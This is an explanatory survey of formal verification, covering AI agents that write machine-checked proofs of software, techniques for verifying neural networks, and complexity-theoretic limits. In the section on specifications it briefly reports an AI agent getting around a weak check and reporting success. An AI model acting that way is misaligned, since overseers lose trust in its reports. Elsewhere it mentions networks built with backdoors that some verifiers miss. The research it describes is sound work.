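Finding loop invariants was an early test of machine learning in verification. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* summarises the progress. Code2Inv, a machine-learning system, solved 80% of 133 small C programs. GPT-3.5 found correct invariants for 50.5% of 106 C programs with a basic prompt and up to 15 attempts, and for 84.9% when researchers gave it common patterns and the verifier's feedback. More recently, reasoning models combined with logic solvers solved all the Code2Inv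 problems. The paper's own method found correct invariants for all 110 of its test programs, including some with arrays and nested loops. All these programs are short, so the results show only that models can find invariants for textbook loops.

Models have since begun to write whole proofs. In 2025, an engineer at Galois, a verification company, found that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, could complete many difficult steps but needed an expert as its "project manager" (*Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*). Early in 2026, *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* described how Claude Code proved one pass of a compiler correct. The researchers gave it guidance in English and wrote none of the formal proof. In July, *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) reported that an agent using Claude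 Opus 4.7 had proved all 318 theorems in a library about regular languages, while earlier AI provers had proved barely one in eight.

By the autumn of 2026, AI agents were verifying widely used software that nobody had designed for verification. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem on 123 open-source libraries that already had fuzz tests, which run code on random inputs and check for crashes. For 239 of these tests, Claude proved that no input under 64 megabytes can cause a crash. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) adds that the work took a few weeks and that the proofs assume that mathematical models of the processor and Linux are accurate.

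The 64-megabyte limit makes the number of inputs finite, but there are more than 2^500,000,000, so the proofs still had to cover all inputs together. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs came to about 180 million lines, or roughly 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

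In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved much more than the absence of crashes for the library that encrypts messages in the Signal app. For example, past messages stay secret even if an attacker later obtains a user's keys. Google DeepMind agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof for the unmodified machine code. People have to trust only about 26,000 lines, which contain the specification and the model of the processor.

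In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had agents copy functions of the standard Python interpreter into Lean and prove theorems about the copies. By November, 4,071 functions had passed review, covering 16% of the interpreter, and the work had produced 418 bug reports. These proofs give a weaker guarantee than those for Signal because they concern the copies, and only tests connect the copies to the C code.

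AI systems are algorithms, so by Rice's theorem no AI prover can succeed on every correct program. Donaldson doubts that AI fundamentally changes the limits of fully automatic verification. He suggests that language models do well because writing a proof is "more like programming than like solving an NP-hard instance".

### What a proof costs now

*Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) estimates the cost of having AI prove seL4 again. The proof has roughly 70,000 to 140,000 separate goals. At $12.60 each, one agent's average on benchmark problems, the model calls would cost $0.9 million to $1.8 million. This estimate is rough because seL4's goals may be harder or easier than the benchmark's, and it excludes the work of choosing the goals, which includes finding the invariants. It is still probably less than the salaries for 25 person-years, although those salaries also paid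 for designing the kernel.

Keeping proofs up to date may also become easier. In 1979, Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that verification would fail in practice because programs keep changing, and a changed program might be as hard to verify as a new one. Donaldson thinks this objection is much weaker if models can repair proofs automatically, and sees growing evidence that they can.

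Writing the specification has not become easier to the same extent. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a company that sells verification, argue that specifications and models are now the bottleneck. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) gives an independent example from security software that AI agents wrote and proved. One encoder was correct for only one of its possible settings, and a key-derivation function mixed up the order of its data. Both passed every check because the specifications did not rule out these errors. In another case, an agent got around a weak check and reported success.

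A proof also covers only the code it is about. The blogger kirancodes ran random tests on a verified version of the compression library zlib and found a buffer overflow. The error was in the software that runs Lean programs, which the proof had assumed to be correct.

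## Which methods of software verification work for networks?

Abstract interpretation works for networks almost unchanged, and training networks to be verifiable serves much the same purpose as coding rules do for programs. Loop invariants help only with recurrent networks. Contracts and human-written proofs work poorly for networks because they depend on a programmer's reasons for writing the code, and training sets weights without such reasons. Every method also needs a specification, and nobody can write one for many networks.

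### Abstract interpretation without widening

A network verifier that bounds each neuron by an interval or a linear formula uses abstract interpretation. A feedforward network has no loops, so the analysis finishes without widening, a step that makes software analysers less precise. A type of network called a monDEQ does have a loop, because it applies the same layer repeatedly until its output settles. According to *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* (2021), the standard analysis typically never finishes on such a loop without widening.

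Even without loops, the bounds get looser with each layer. Suppose each layer replaces two numbers x and y with x + y and x − y, with biases that keep every ReLU active. Leaving the biases aside, two such layers turn x and y into 2x and 2y. If x and y lie between −1 and 1, the true results lie between −2 and 2. Interval arithmetic gives −4 to 4, because it treats x + y and x − y as independent. Each further pair of layers doubles this overestimate, so after 20 layers the interval is 1,024 times as wide as the true range.

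Linear bounds avoid this error, but unstable ReLUs introduce others. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, measured the effect on classifiers of handwritten digits. Their improved form of interval arithmetic overestimated the number of unstable ReLUs by less than 0.4% in the first two layers, but by up to 36.8% in the third. Simple intervals overestimated the number in the third layer by 128.5%.

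Urban and Miné (2021) explain in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* that errors accumulate in software analysis too. The C analyzer Astrée reduces these errors with more than 40 kinds of abstraction, each for a particular aspect of the code. A ReLU network repeats one kind of step, so its verifiers mostly regain precision by splitting ReLUs into cases.

### Invariants for recurrent networks

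A verifier can unroll a recurrent network up to a step limit, but the unrolled network grows with the limit. Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, use an invariant instead. Their example has one memory value m, which starts at 0. At each step the network reads an input x between −3 and 3, outputs ReLU(m + x) and stores the result as the new m. To show that the output stays below 16 for five steps, they use the invariant that m is at most 3(t − 1) when step t begins:

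1. At step 1, m is 0, and so is 3(1 − 1).
2. If m is at most 3(t − 1), the new value is at most 3(t − 1) + 3 = 3t, which is the limit for the next step.
3. The output at step t is therefore at most 3t, and so at most 15 within five steps.

The last two points each concern a single step, so a feedforward verifier can check them. Jacoby and colleagues turn the memory value into an ordinary input, add another input for the time t, and run Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. Their tool also searches for the invariant by trying limits of the form α(t − 1). It raises α if the limit fails to carry over to the next step and lowers α if the limit is too weak to prove the property. When several memory values affect each other, a mixed-integer solver generates candidate limits for all of them together.

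On a small network that recognises speakers, the tool answered a 180-step query in 2.5 seconds, while a tool based on unrolling had not finished after 24 hours. Jacoby and colleagues also tried 2,850 queries of 2 to 20 steps on six networks of about 220 neurons. The tool proved 1,919 (67%), with a median time of about 5 seconds per query, and left the rest undecided. These queries tested only whether a small change could make the second-ranked speaker overtake the first, which is a weaker property than full local robustness.

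The tool proved fewer queries as the number of steps grew, because its limits rise steadily with t while the neurons' values usually don't grow much. The rising limits also mean that such an invariant can't be used to prove that an output stays below a fixed value forever, unless α is 0. More flexible invariants could help, and Jacoby and colleagues cite a method by Zhang and colleagues that describes the possible memory values by regions with flat sides.

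### Contracts for layers

Programmers split a large proof into parts by giving each function a contract, which states what must be true of the function's inputs and what will then be true of its output. They can write the contract because they know what the function is for. A layer of a trained network has no stated purpose, so Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, tried to infer contracts from the network's behaviour.

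Their contracts are activation patterns for some of the neurons in a layer. In a small example, the first layer computes a = ReLU(x1 − x2) and b = ReLU(x1 + x2), and the second computes

c = ReLU(0.5a − 0.2b) and d = ReLU(0.1b − 0.5a).

The scores for the two classes are c − d and d − c. The contract for the second layer is that if c is positive and d is 0, the network chooses the first class, whatever the inputs were. A separate proof then shows which inputs satisfy the condition on c and d. For instance, if x1 > x2 and x1 + x2 ≤ 0, then a is positive and b is 0, so c is positive and d is 0.

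Gopinath and colleagues applied this to three queries about an aircraft network, each checking whether the advice is always "clear of conflict" in some range of situations. They used training data to learn a pattern in the fifth layer that was associated with this advice. For the first query, Reluplex took 5 minutes to prove that the pattern guarantees the advice and 2 minutes to prove that every allowed input produces the pattern, compared with 31 minutes for a direct proof. However, the first of these proofs succeeded only after they had fixed the states of 48 of the layer's 50 neurons, which makes the contract too long to explain much about what the layer is for.

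For the other two queries, no single pattern covered all the allowed inputs. The best pattern covered 69% of the relevant training examples for one query and 58% for the other. Gopinath and colleagues split each query into many pieces and checked the pieces in parallel. The longest piece took 2 hours and 10 minutes for a query on which Reluplex had timed out after 12 hours, and an hour and a half for a query that had taken Reluplex 5 hours. Some of this speedup comes from the parallel computing rather than from the contracts.

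Contracts are more natural for whole networks, because engineers know what a network should do in a larger system. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018) proposed such contracts for autonomous vehicles in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) likewise places contracts at the interfaces between networks and conventional software. But someone still has to prove that the network satisfies its contract, which is the original verification problem.

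### Proofs written by people

People can write proofs about networks whose weights they chose themselves. Bollig's three-neuron network, which computes the larger of two numbers, has a two-line proof because each neuron has a known purpose. Nobody can explain trained weights this way, so a person would have to work through cases, which a computer does better. AI provers probably face the same obstacle, since they have no programmer's reasoning to reconstruct.

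Researchers can still use proof assistants to check a network verifier's results. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker for Marabou's proofs of safety. The checker is written in a language in which researchers can also prove it correct. It uses exact arithmetic, which makes it slower. Researchers have also used proof assistants to prove general theorems about networks, for example that a training method for single-layer networks converges, but these theorems don't establish what any particular trained network does.

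### Training networks to be verifiable

Coding rules ban constructions that are hard to verify. The equivalent for networks is to penalise hard-to-verify features during training. Xiao and colleagues began by setting small weights to zero, which shortens the verifier's linear programs. Before this change, the verifier proved 19% of images robust for one digit classifier when given an hour per image. With the sparser weights, it proved 89% when given two minutes per image, and the classifier's accuracy fell only from 99.17% to 98.99%.

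They then penalised unstable ReLUs. When a ReLU is stable, the bounds l and u on its weighted sum have the same sign, so their product is positive. Xiao and colleagues added the term −tanh(1 + l·u) for each ReLU to the quantity that training minimises. This term is close to 1 when the product is very negative and close to −1 when it is large and positive, so training pushes both bounds to the same side of 0. The table gives percentages of test images without and with this penalty:

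| Images and allowed change per pixel | Correctly classified | Withstood an attack | Proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.1 | 98.94 → 98.68 | 95.12 → 95.13 | 91.58 → 94.33 |
| Digits, 0.3 | 97.75 → 97.33 | 91.64 → 92.05 | 77.99 → 80.68 |
| Small photographs, 2/255 | 64.64 → 61.12 | 51.58 → 49.92 | 45.53 → 45.93 |
| Small photographs, 8/255 | 50.69 → 40.45 | 31.28 → 26.78 | 7.09 → 20.27 |

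In the last row, the share of images proved robust almost tripled, but accuracy fell by ten percentage points. The network also withstood fewer attacks, so the penalty probably made the network easier to verify without making it more robust. The gap between the share of images that withstood the attack and the share proved robust shrank from 24 points to less than 7.

Certified training aims for tight bounds directly, by computing bounds on the network's output at every training step and penalising the worst output they allow. Xiao and colleagues report that a network Mirman and colleagues trained this way classified 54.2% of the photographs correctly and was provably robust on 35.2%, for a change slightly below 8/255. Both figures are higher than those for the stability penalty. The classifier trained for changes of 8/255 in Ladner and colleagues' 2026 report did about as well.

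A newer method, from Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) in *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency*, doesn't need bounds during training. For each training image, it searches nearby for a version that changes the neurons' weighted sums as much as possible, and then penalises the difference. Liu and colleagues tested it on a digit classifier with 1.9 million parameters, giving α,β-CROWN two minutes per image:

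| Training method | Accuracy | Proved robust at 0.1 | At 0.2 | At 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best result of three older methods | 99.3% | 94.5% | 2.3% | 0% |
| Liu and colleagues' method | 99.0% | 96.6% | 46.3% | 0% |
| The same, combined with Xiao and colleagues' penalty | 98.8% | 96.6% | 88.5% | 38.9% |

Such combinations don't always help. On a smaller network, combining the new method with standard training against attacks lowered accuracy by 5.7 points and the share of inputs proved robust to perturbations of size 0.2 by 11.8 points.

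Recent work has reduced the loss of accuracy. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) trains a verifiable network to imitate one that resists attacks but is harder to verify. For small photographs and pixel changes of 8/255, this raised accuracy and left robustness about the same. The networks are still small, though. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses networks with seven layers and images of at most 64 × 64 pixels.

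*Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) objects that methods of this kind do not verify the original network. Coding rules also require programmers to change their code, but a programmer can often replace recursion with a loop that computes the same results. Retraining, by contrast, changes what the network computes and makes it less accurate.

### Transformers written as programs

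Another approach is to replace the network with a readable program. C-RASP is a small programming language whose programs describe computations that transformers can learn. Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, developed the first automatic verifier for it. A C-RASP program is a list of rules, evaluated at every position of a word. These four rules recognise balanced brackets:

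- L is the number of "[" so far.
- R is the number of "]" so far.
- V is true if L < R.
- D is true if V has never been true and L = R.

The program accepts a word if D is true at the end. For example, it rejects "[]][" because V is true at the third bracket, although the final counts are equal.

Jiang and colleagues translate such programs into Lustre, a language for embedded control software, where each count becomes a variable that changes once per letter. Kind 2, an existing verifier for Lustre, can then prove that two programs accept the same words, however long, or find a word on which they differ. The problem is undecidable in general, so Kind 2 cannot settle every case.

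They tested this on 18 sets of words. For each set, they started from a correct program and searched for a simpler one, correcting the search with every difference that Kind 2 found between the two. This succeeded for 15 sets within the five-minute limit. For balanced brackets, a search using only examples found a program that was right on 99.5% of the test words. With Kind 2's help, the search found one that was provably right on all words.

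However, this test requires an existing correct program. The new programs also come from a search over possible programs rather than from trained transformers, so the proofs don't apply to any language model in use. No C-RASP program can check whether a word contains an even number of a's. Jiang and colleagues leave robustness to future work.

### Saying what a network should do

Local robustness takes one line to state, and engineers could write specifications for the aircraft networks because the inputs are physical measurements. But "recognises every pedestrian" is hard to specify because nobody can define in terms of pixels which images show a pedestrian.

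Cordeiro and colleagues explain that people usually can't precisely define even the inputs a network will receive in use. Researchers therefore verify small regions around known images. Such a proof doesn't cover a pedestrian who looks unlike anyone in those images. Robustness also requires only that the network's outputs within a region be consistent with each other, so a network can be robust even if it misses the pedestrian throughout the region.

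They argue mainly that network verification has become a programming-language problem. VNN-LIB, the competition's query format, has no formally defined meaning and can't express a property that relates two networks. A robustness query for a single small image takes about two thousand lines.

Translating between a program and a network causes further errors. A yes-or-no value in the program becomes a 0 or a 1 in the network, but the query usually allows every number in between, so a verifier may report a violation at the meaningless input 0.97. Requiring exactly 0 or 1 adds cases and makes the query much harder. Rounding also causes errors. Cordeiro and colleagues cite researchers who built networks with backdoors undetectable by verifiers that ignore rounding. Even a verifier that models rounding needs the order of all the additions, which the standard file format for networks doesn't specify.

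Two newer languages, CAISAR and Vehicle, automatically translate a user's short specification into queries. Vehicle can also turn the same specification into a training penalty, so that the network is trained to satisfy the property being verified. Cordeiro and colleagues would ideally like one language for training, specifications and proofs, but they consider precisely specified interfaces between existing tools more realistic for now.

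Better specification languages would prevent many mistakes in stating and translating requirements, but the underlying queries would still be NP-hard. Better languages also would not supply a missing definition, such as what counts as a pedestrian in an image. Vehicle lets a user define "robust" once and apply it to a whole dataset, but people still have to label which images show a pedestrian.

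## Is a decidable but NP-hard problem better than an undecidable one?

A decidable but NP-hard problem is better than an undecidable one, but the advantage is smaller than it sounds. Given enough time, a complete network verifier settles every query, whereas no sound proof method can prove every safe program safe. However, the verifier could take trillions of years, and program verification is also decidable on real computers because their memory is finite. The more useful difference is that a feedforward network always finishes after a short, fixed computation, so anyone can check a reported violation by running the network once.

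### What more time can buy

A complete verifier for ReLU networks needs no human insight. It can keep splitting ReLUs until it has an answer, so it fails only if it runs out of time or memory. A software verifier may also fail because it lacks an invariant, and then a faster computer doesn't necessarily help. For example, an interval analysis that raises a false alarm will raise the same alarm on any machine.

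A software verifier could also search exhaustively, listing every possible proof in some formal system, shortest first, until one shows that the program is safe. This works for every program that the system can prove safe, but because the halting problem is undecidable, no sound system can prove every safe program safe. For some safe programs the search never ends, and no general method distinguishes these from programs whose proofs the search has not yet reached. Verifying a network with n ReLUs requires solving at most 2ⁿ linear programs, a limit known before the search begins.

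That limit has little practical use if n is 100 and every ReLU is unstable, because trying 2¹⁰⁰ patterns at a billion per second would take about 4 × 10¹³ years, nearly 3,000 times the age of the universe. A computer a million times faster could handle only 20 more ReLUs in the same time. Progress therefore has to come mainly from search methods that avoid trying most of the patterns.

Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, thinks NP-completeness is no longer a reason to give up on a problem. In *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), Fortnow points to tools that solve or closely approximate many practical instances of satisfiability, mixed-integer programming and the travelling salesman problem, and calls NP-completeness "a starting point to try other approaches". In *Does Programming Help You Understand Complexity?* (2026), Fortnow adds that people rarely meet a satisfiability problem they can't solve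 unless they go looking for one. This is an expert's impression and not a measurement, but it is relevant to network verification because a mixed-integer program can express any query about a ReLU network with bounded inputs.

A better worst-case guarantee doesn't necessarily make a better tool. After a new algorithm refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026, people discussed whether some version of it could speed up practical satisfiability solvers. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that the algorithm will never beat conflict-driven clause learning, the technique that NeuralSAT adapts for neural networks. Conflict-driven clause learning still takes exponential time on some formulas.

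### Programs also run on finite machines

The proof that program verification is undecidable assumes unlimited memory, which no computer has. A computer with 16 gigabytes of memory has about 1.4 × 10¹¹ bits, so its memory can be in at most 2 to the power 1.4 × 10¹¹ states. An algorithm could in principle explore every state a program can reach and check whether any violates an assertion. So part of the contrast between programs and networks comes from assuming unlimited memory only for programs.

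If we idealise networks in the same way, by letting them run for any number of steps in exact arithmetic, verifying them becomes undecidable too. Conversely, verifying a program with no loops and only linear arithmetic on real numbers is in NP, as it is for a ReLU network. The undecidability comes from unlimited running time, which either kind of system can have.

The objection is correct, but it doesn't make the two problems equally hard. If a program has n bits of memory, deciding whether it can reach an error is PSPACE-complete by a standard result, and most theorists believe that PSPACE is larger than NP. A small program shows the difference:

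```c
uint64_t t = 0;        // a 64-bit counter
while (true) {
    t = t + 1;
    assert(t != 0);
}
```

The assertion fails when the counter overflows to 0 after 2⁶⁴ passes, which would take 585 years at a billion passes per second. A programmer can see this error by reading the code, but unless NP equals PSPACE, some programs have errors with no short, quickly checked proof. For a network, an input that violates the property is always such a proof.

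The complexity also depends on how a query specifies the memory size. A number such as "16 gigabytes" takes only a few symbols to write. If the size is given this way, the problem is EXPSPACE-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists even if P = NP. Limiting programs to finite memory therefore makes verification decidable, but it remains provably infeasible in the worst case.

In practice, treating memory as unlimited often makes verification easier. The invariant 2s = i(i − 1) proves the summing loop safe for integers of any length. A verifier that relied on the finite number of states would have to handle each memory size separately and would have too many states to explore.

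### Worst-case classes and actual cost

For a user with a deadline, a timeout is no more informative than an "unknown". Ladner and colleagues explain that in the network verification competition, a timeout, a crash and an "unknown" all score 0, while a correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150 points. SuperSimple, one of the 13 tools in 2026, isn't complete. It searches for a violation, then computes bounds without splitting any ReLUs, and returns "unknown" if neither settles the query. It finished ninth, ahead of the complete verifier nnenum, although nnenum entered only half of the main benchmarks.

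A user can restart a complete verifier with a longer time limit and will eventually get an answer, but usually can't tell beforehand whether that will take an hour or a century. Konstantin Kaulen, who contributed a benchmark of image classifiers trained to be verifiable, argues in the competition report that better training has limited practical value if verifiers cannot establish the resulting guarantees with a reasonable amount of computation.

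The same gap between theory and practice also works in the verifier's favour, as it does for the aircraft networks with their 2³⁰⁰ activation patterns. Here are some results from earlier sections next to their worst-case classes:

| Problem | Worst case | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft networks with 300 ReLUs | NP-complete | All 186 queries settled |
| Small vision transformers, exact arithmetic | Not known to be decidable | 61.5% of 200 queries settled |
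| Networks written as C code | Decidable | 11% of 912 tasks answered correctly, on average over eight software verifiers |
| Run-time errors in C programs with unlimited memory | Undecidable | 132,000 lines of Airbus software proved free of them in 80 minutes |

The tasks in the rows aren't equally difficult, since different people chose the queries and the developers of Astrée tuned it to the Airbus code. Still, one of the most impressive results was on the undecidable problem, and the tools in the third row did badly on a decidable one. The actual difficulty of verifying a network or program depends on features that a complexity class doesn't capture, such as how many neurons are unstable or whether a loop has a simple invariant.

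### How long is a proof of safety?

A user can check a reported violation without trusting the verifier, but can check a "safe" verdict this way only if the verifier also outputs a proof. Proving the verifier itself correct would be another solution, but *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) considers this close to infeasible for a mature tool. Building a small, trustworthy program that checks proofs is much easier.

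Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, added such proofs to the verifier Marabou. A small example shows what they contain. Take the network

y = ReLU(−2 · ReLU(x1 − x2)),

with x1 between 2 and 3, x2 between −1 and 1, and forbidden outputs from 0.25 to 0.5. The proof is a tree with three leaves:

1. **The inner ReLU is inactive.** Then x1 − x2 is at most 0, but the input limits make it at least 2 − 1 = 1.
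2. **The inner ReLU is active and the outer one inactive.** Then y is 0, which is below 0.25.
3. **Both are active.** Then −2(x1 − x2) is at least 0, but the input limits make it at most −2.

In a larger proof, most leaves store a list of multipliers, as in Farkas' lemma. The checker confirms that every split covers both states of a ReLU, then multiplies and adds the constraints at each leaf to show the contradiction. It never divides, which makes rounding errors less of a problem.

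Isac and colleagues tested this on 180 queries about the aircraft networks. Marabou found 113 of them safe and produced a proof for each. The proofs had more than 1.46 million leaves in total, or about 13,000 per proof. The checker rejected 77 leaves, and 97 of the 113 proofs passed. A slower solver with more reliable arithmetic confirmed each of the 77 rejected leaves in under 20 seconds, so the "safe" verdicts were right even though some of the proofs were flawed. Recording the proofs increased the running time by 5.7% on average, and checking them took about a third as long as the original verification.

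Later measurements show that memory can be a bigger problem than time. Marabou's proofs also contain lemmas, which are tighter bounds that it deduces along the way. For example, if z = ReLU(s) and z is at most 5, then s is also at most 5. Marabou stores such lemmas as soon as it finds them, but many turn out to be unnecessary. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, remove them in two steps:

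1. They trace which lemmas the contradiction at each leaf uses, which earlier lemmas those depend on, and so on. They delete all the others.
2. They look for contradictions that are stronger than necessary. If the constraints at a leaf add up to 0 ≤ −2, the proof can do without some of the tighter bounds, as long as the right-hand side stays below 0.

The table shows the average number of multiplier lists, one for each leaf or lemma, and the average time to check a proof:

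| Networks | ReLUs | Lists before | Lists after | Checking before | Checking after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot navigation | 32 | 25,550 | 8,017 | 0.3 s | 0.1 s |
| Sentence classifiers | 128 | 55,067 | 10,119 | 5.9 s | 1.0 s |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 300 | 302,021 | 52,890 | 66 s | 8 s |
| Digit classifier | 1,750 | 49,202 | 8,820 | 1,633 s | 266 s |

The proofs are far shorter than the worst case. Even the robot networks have about 4.3 billion activation patterns. The number of ReLUs also predicts proof size poorly, since the digit classifier has nearly six times as many as an aircraft network but needed far fewer lists. For that classifier, however, checking the original proofs took longer than the verification, which averaged 1,278 seconds.

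These averages cover only queries that every version of the tool solved, so they leave out the hardest ones. Without minimisation, the tool solved 123 of the 180 aircraft queries and ran out of memory at 16 gigabytes on the other 57. With only the first step of minimisation, it solved 151, and the other 29 reached the five-hour time limit without running out of memory. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) also warns that storing a whole proof can take a lot of memory even for a small network, because the proof grows with the number of splits. Isac and colleagues used only competition benchmarks that the proof-producing Marabou could handle reasonably well, so their results leave out the large image classifiers that faster verifiers can handle.

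Better engineering can shorten many proofs, but it can't guarantee short ones for all safe networks unless NP = coNP. A checked proof may also be about the wrong computation. In *TorchLean*, George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) favour formal guarantees and present a system they built in Lean that both runs networks and checks proofs from other verifiers. But they warn that, even apart from rounding, two programs may treat the edges of an image differently. They write that a robustness proof that assumes the wrong convention is "still a certificate, but not for the intended computation".

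### Proofs about programs

No algorithm can compute a limit on proof length for each program such that every safe program has a safety proof within its limit. If one could, a verifier could try all proofs up to that length and call the program unsafe if none worked, which would decide the halting problem. Such a limit is uncomputable even if we consider only the programs that a given formal system can prove safe. A network's safety proof needs at most 2ⁿ leaves, each with a refutation of polynomial length, so its length has a computable, though exponential, limit.

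But proofs about programs are often short compared with the number of cases they cover. One line of algebra covers every run of the summing loop, while a proof for a robot network with 32 ReLUs needs thousands of cases. The proof for seL4, an operating-system kernel, is long but covers every run.

Although program verification is undecidable, it is often easier than neural network verification in one respect. In *AI and Intro Theory*, Fortnow suggests that people have usually known how well-designed programs work, or at least how they are supposed to work, despite Rice's theorem, whereas we can mostly only observe a neural network's inputs and outputs. The claim about networks is too strong for verification, because a verifier uses every weight. But a verifier usually has no explanation of what the neurons are for, so it can't replace thousands of cases with one general argument.

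### What would P = NP change?

If P = NP, a polynomial-time algorithm could settle every query about a ReLU network. NP would also equal coNP, so every safe network would have a short proof of safety.

Program verification would also become easier if P = NP, though it would remain undecidable. Deciding whether a program has a safety proof of at most N symbols is in NP, if we measure the running time against N, because a proof checker can quickly test any candidate. Fortnow notes that if P = NP, we could efficiently find a proof of any theorem whose formal proof is not too long. This would include theorems stating that a particular program is safe. So for both programs and networks, finding a proof short enough to be useful is a search problem in NP, and the two differ mainly in the cases where no short proof exists.

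These consequences would matter in practice only if the algorithm were fast. An algorithm that took n¹⁰⁰ steps would run in polynomial time but would be too slow to verify any network of interest. The same applies to cryptography. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, report that everything from bank transactions to nuclear secrets is at risk if AI solves P versus NP. That risk arises only if the answer is P = NP and the algorithm is practical.

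Fortnow also argues that AI already provides many of the benefits people once hoped to get from P = NP, and asks what P = NP would still be needed for, apart from breaking codes. Complete verification of large networks is a plausible answer. In 2026 the best verifier left a fifth of the CIFAR-100 image queries undecided, although its developers had also proposed that benchmark and had removed the easiest queries beforehand.

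The question was still open on 3 December 2026, when Fortnow's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) called it the biggest open problem in mathematics and told readers not to expect AI to settle it soon. The proofs of VP ≠ VNP from the month before don't answer it. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that they concern computations built only from additions and multiplications. These need more than polynomially many steps to find the permanent of a matrix, which is like the determinant but without the minus signs. A verifier can also compare numbers and choose its next step based on the result, so the proofs don't rule out a fast verifier.

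A proof of P ≠ NP would confirm that no polynomial-time algorithm verifies all ReLU networks, as most researchers already assume. But NP could still equal coNP, in which case every safe network would have a short proof of safety that is quick to check, although finding it could take exponential time.
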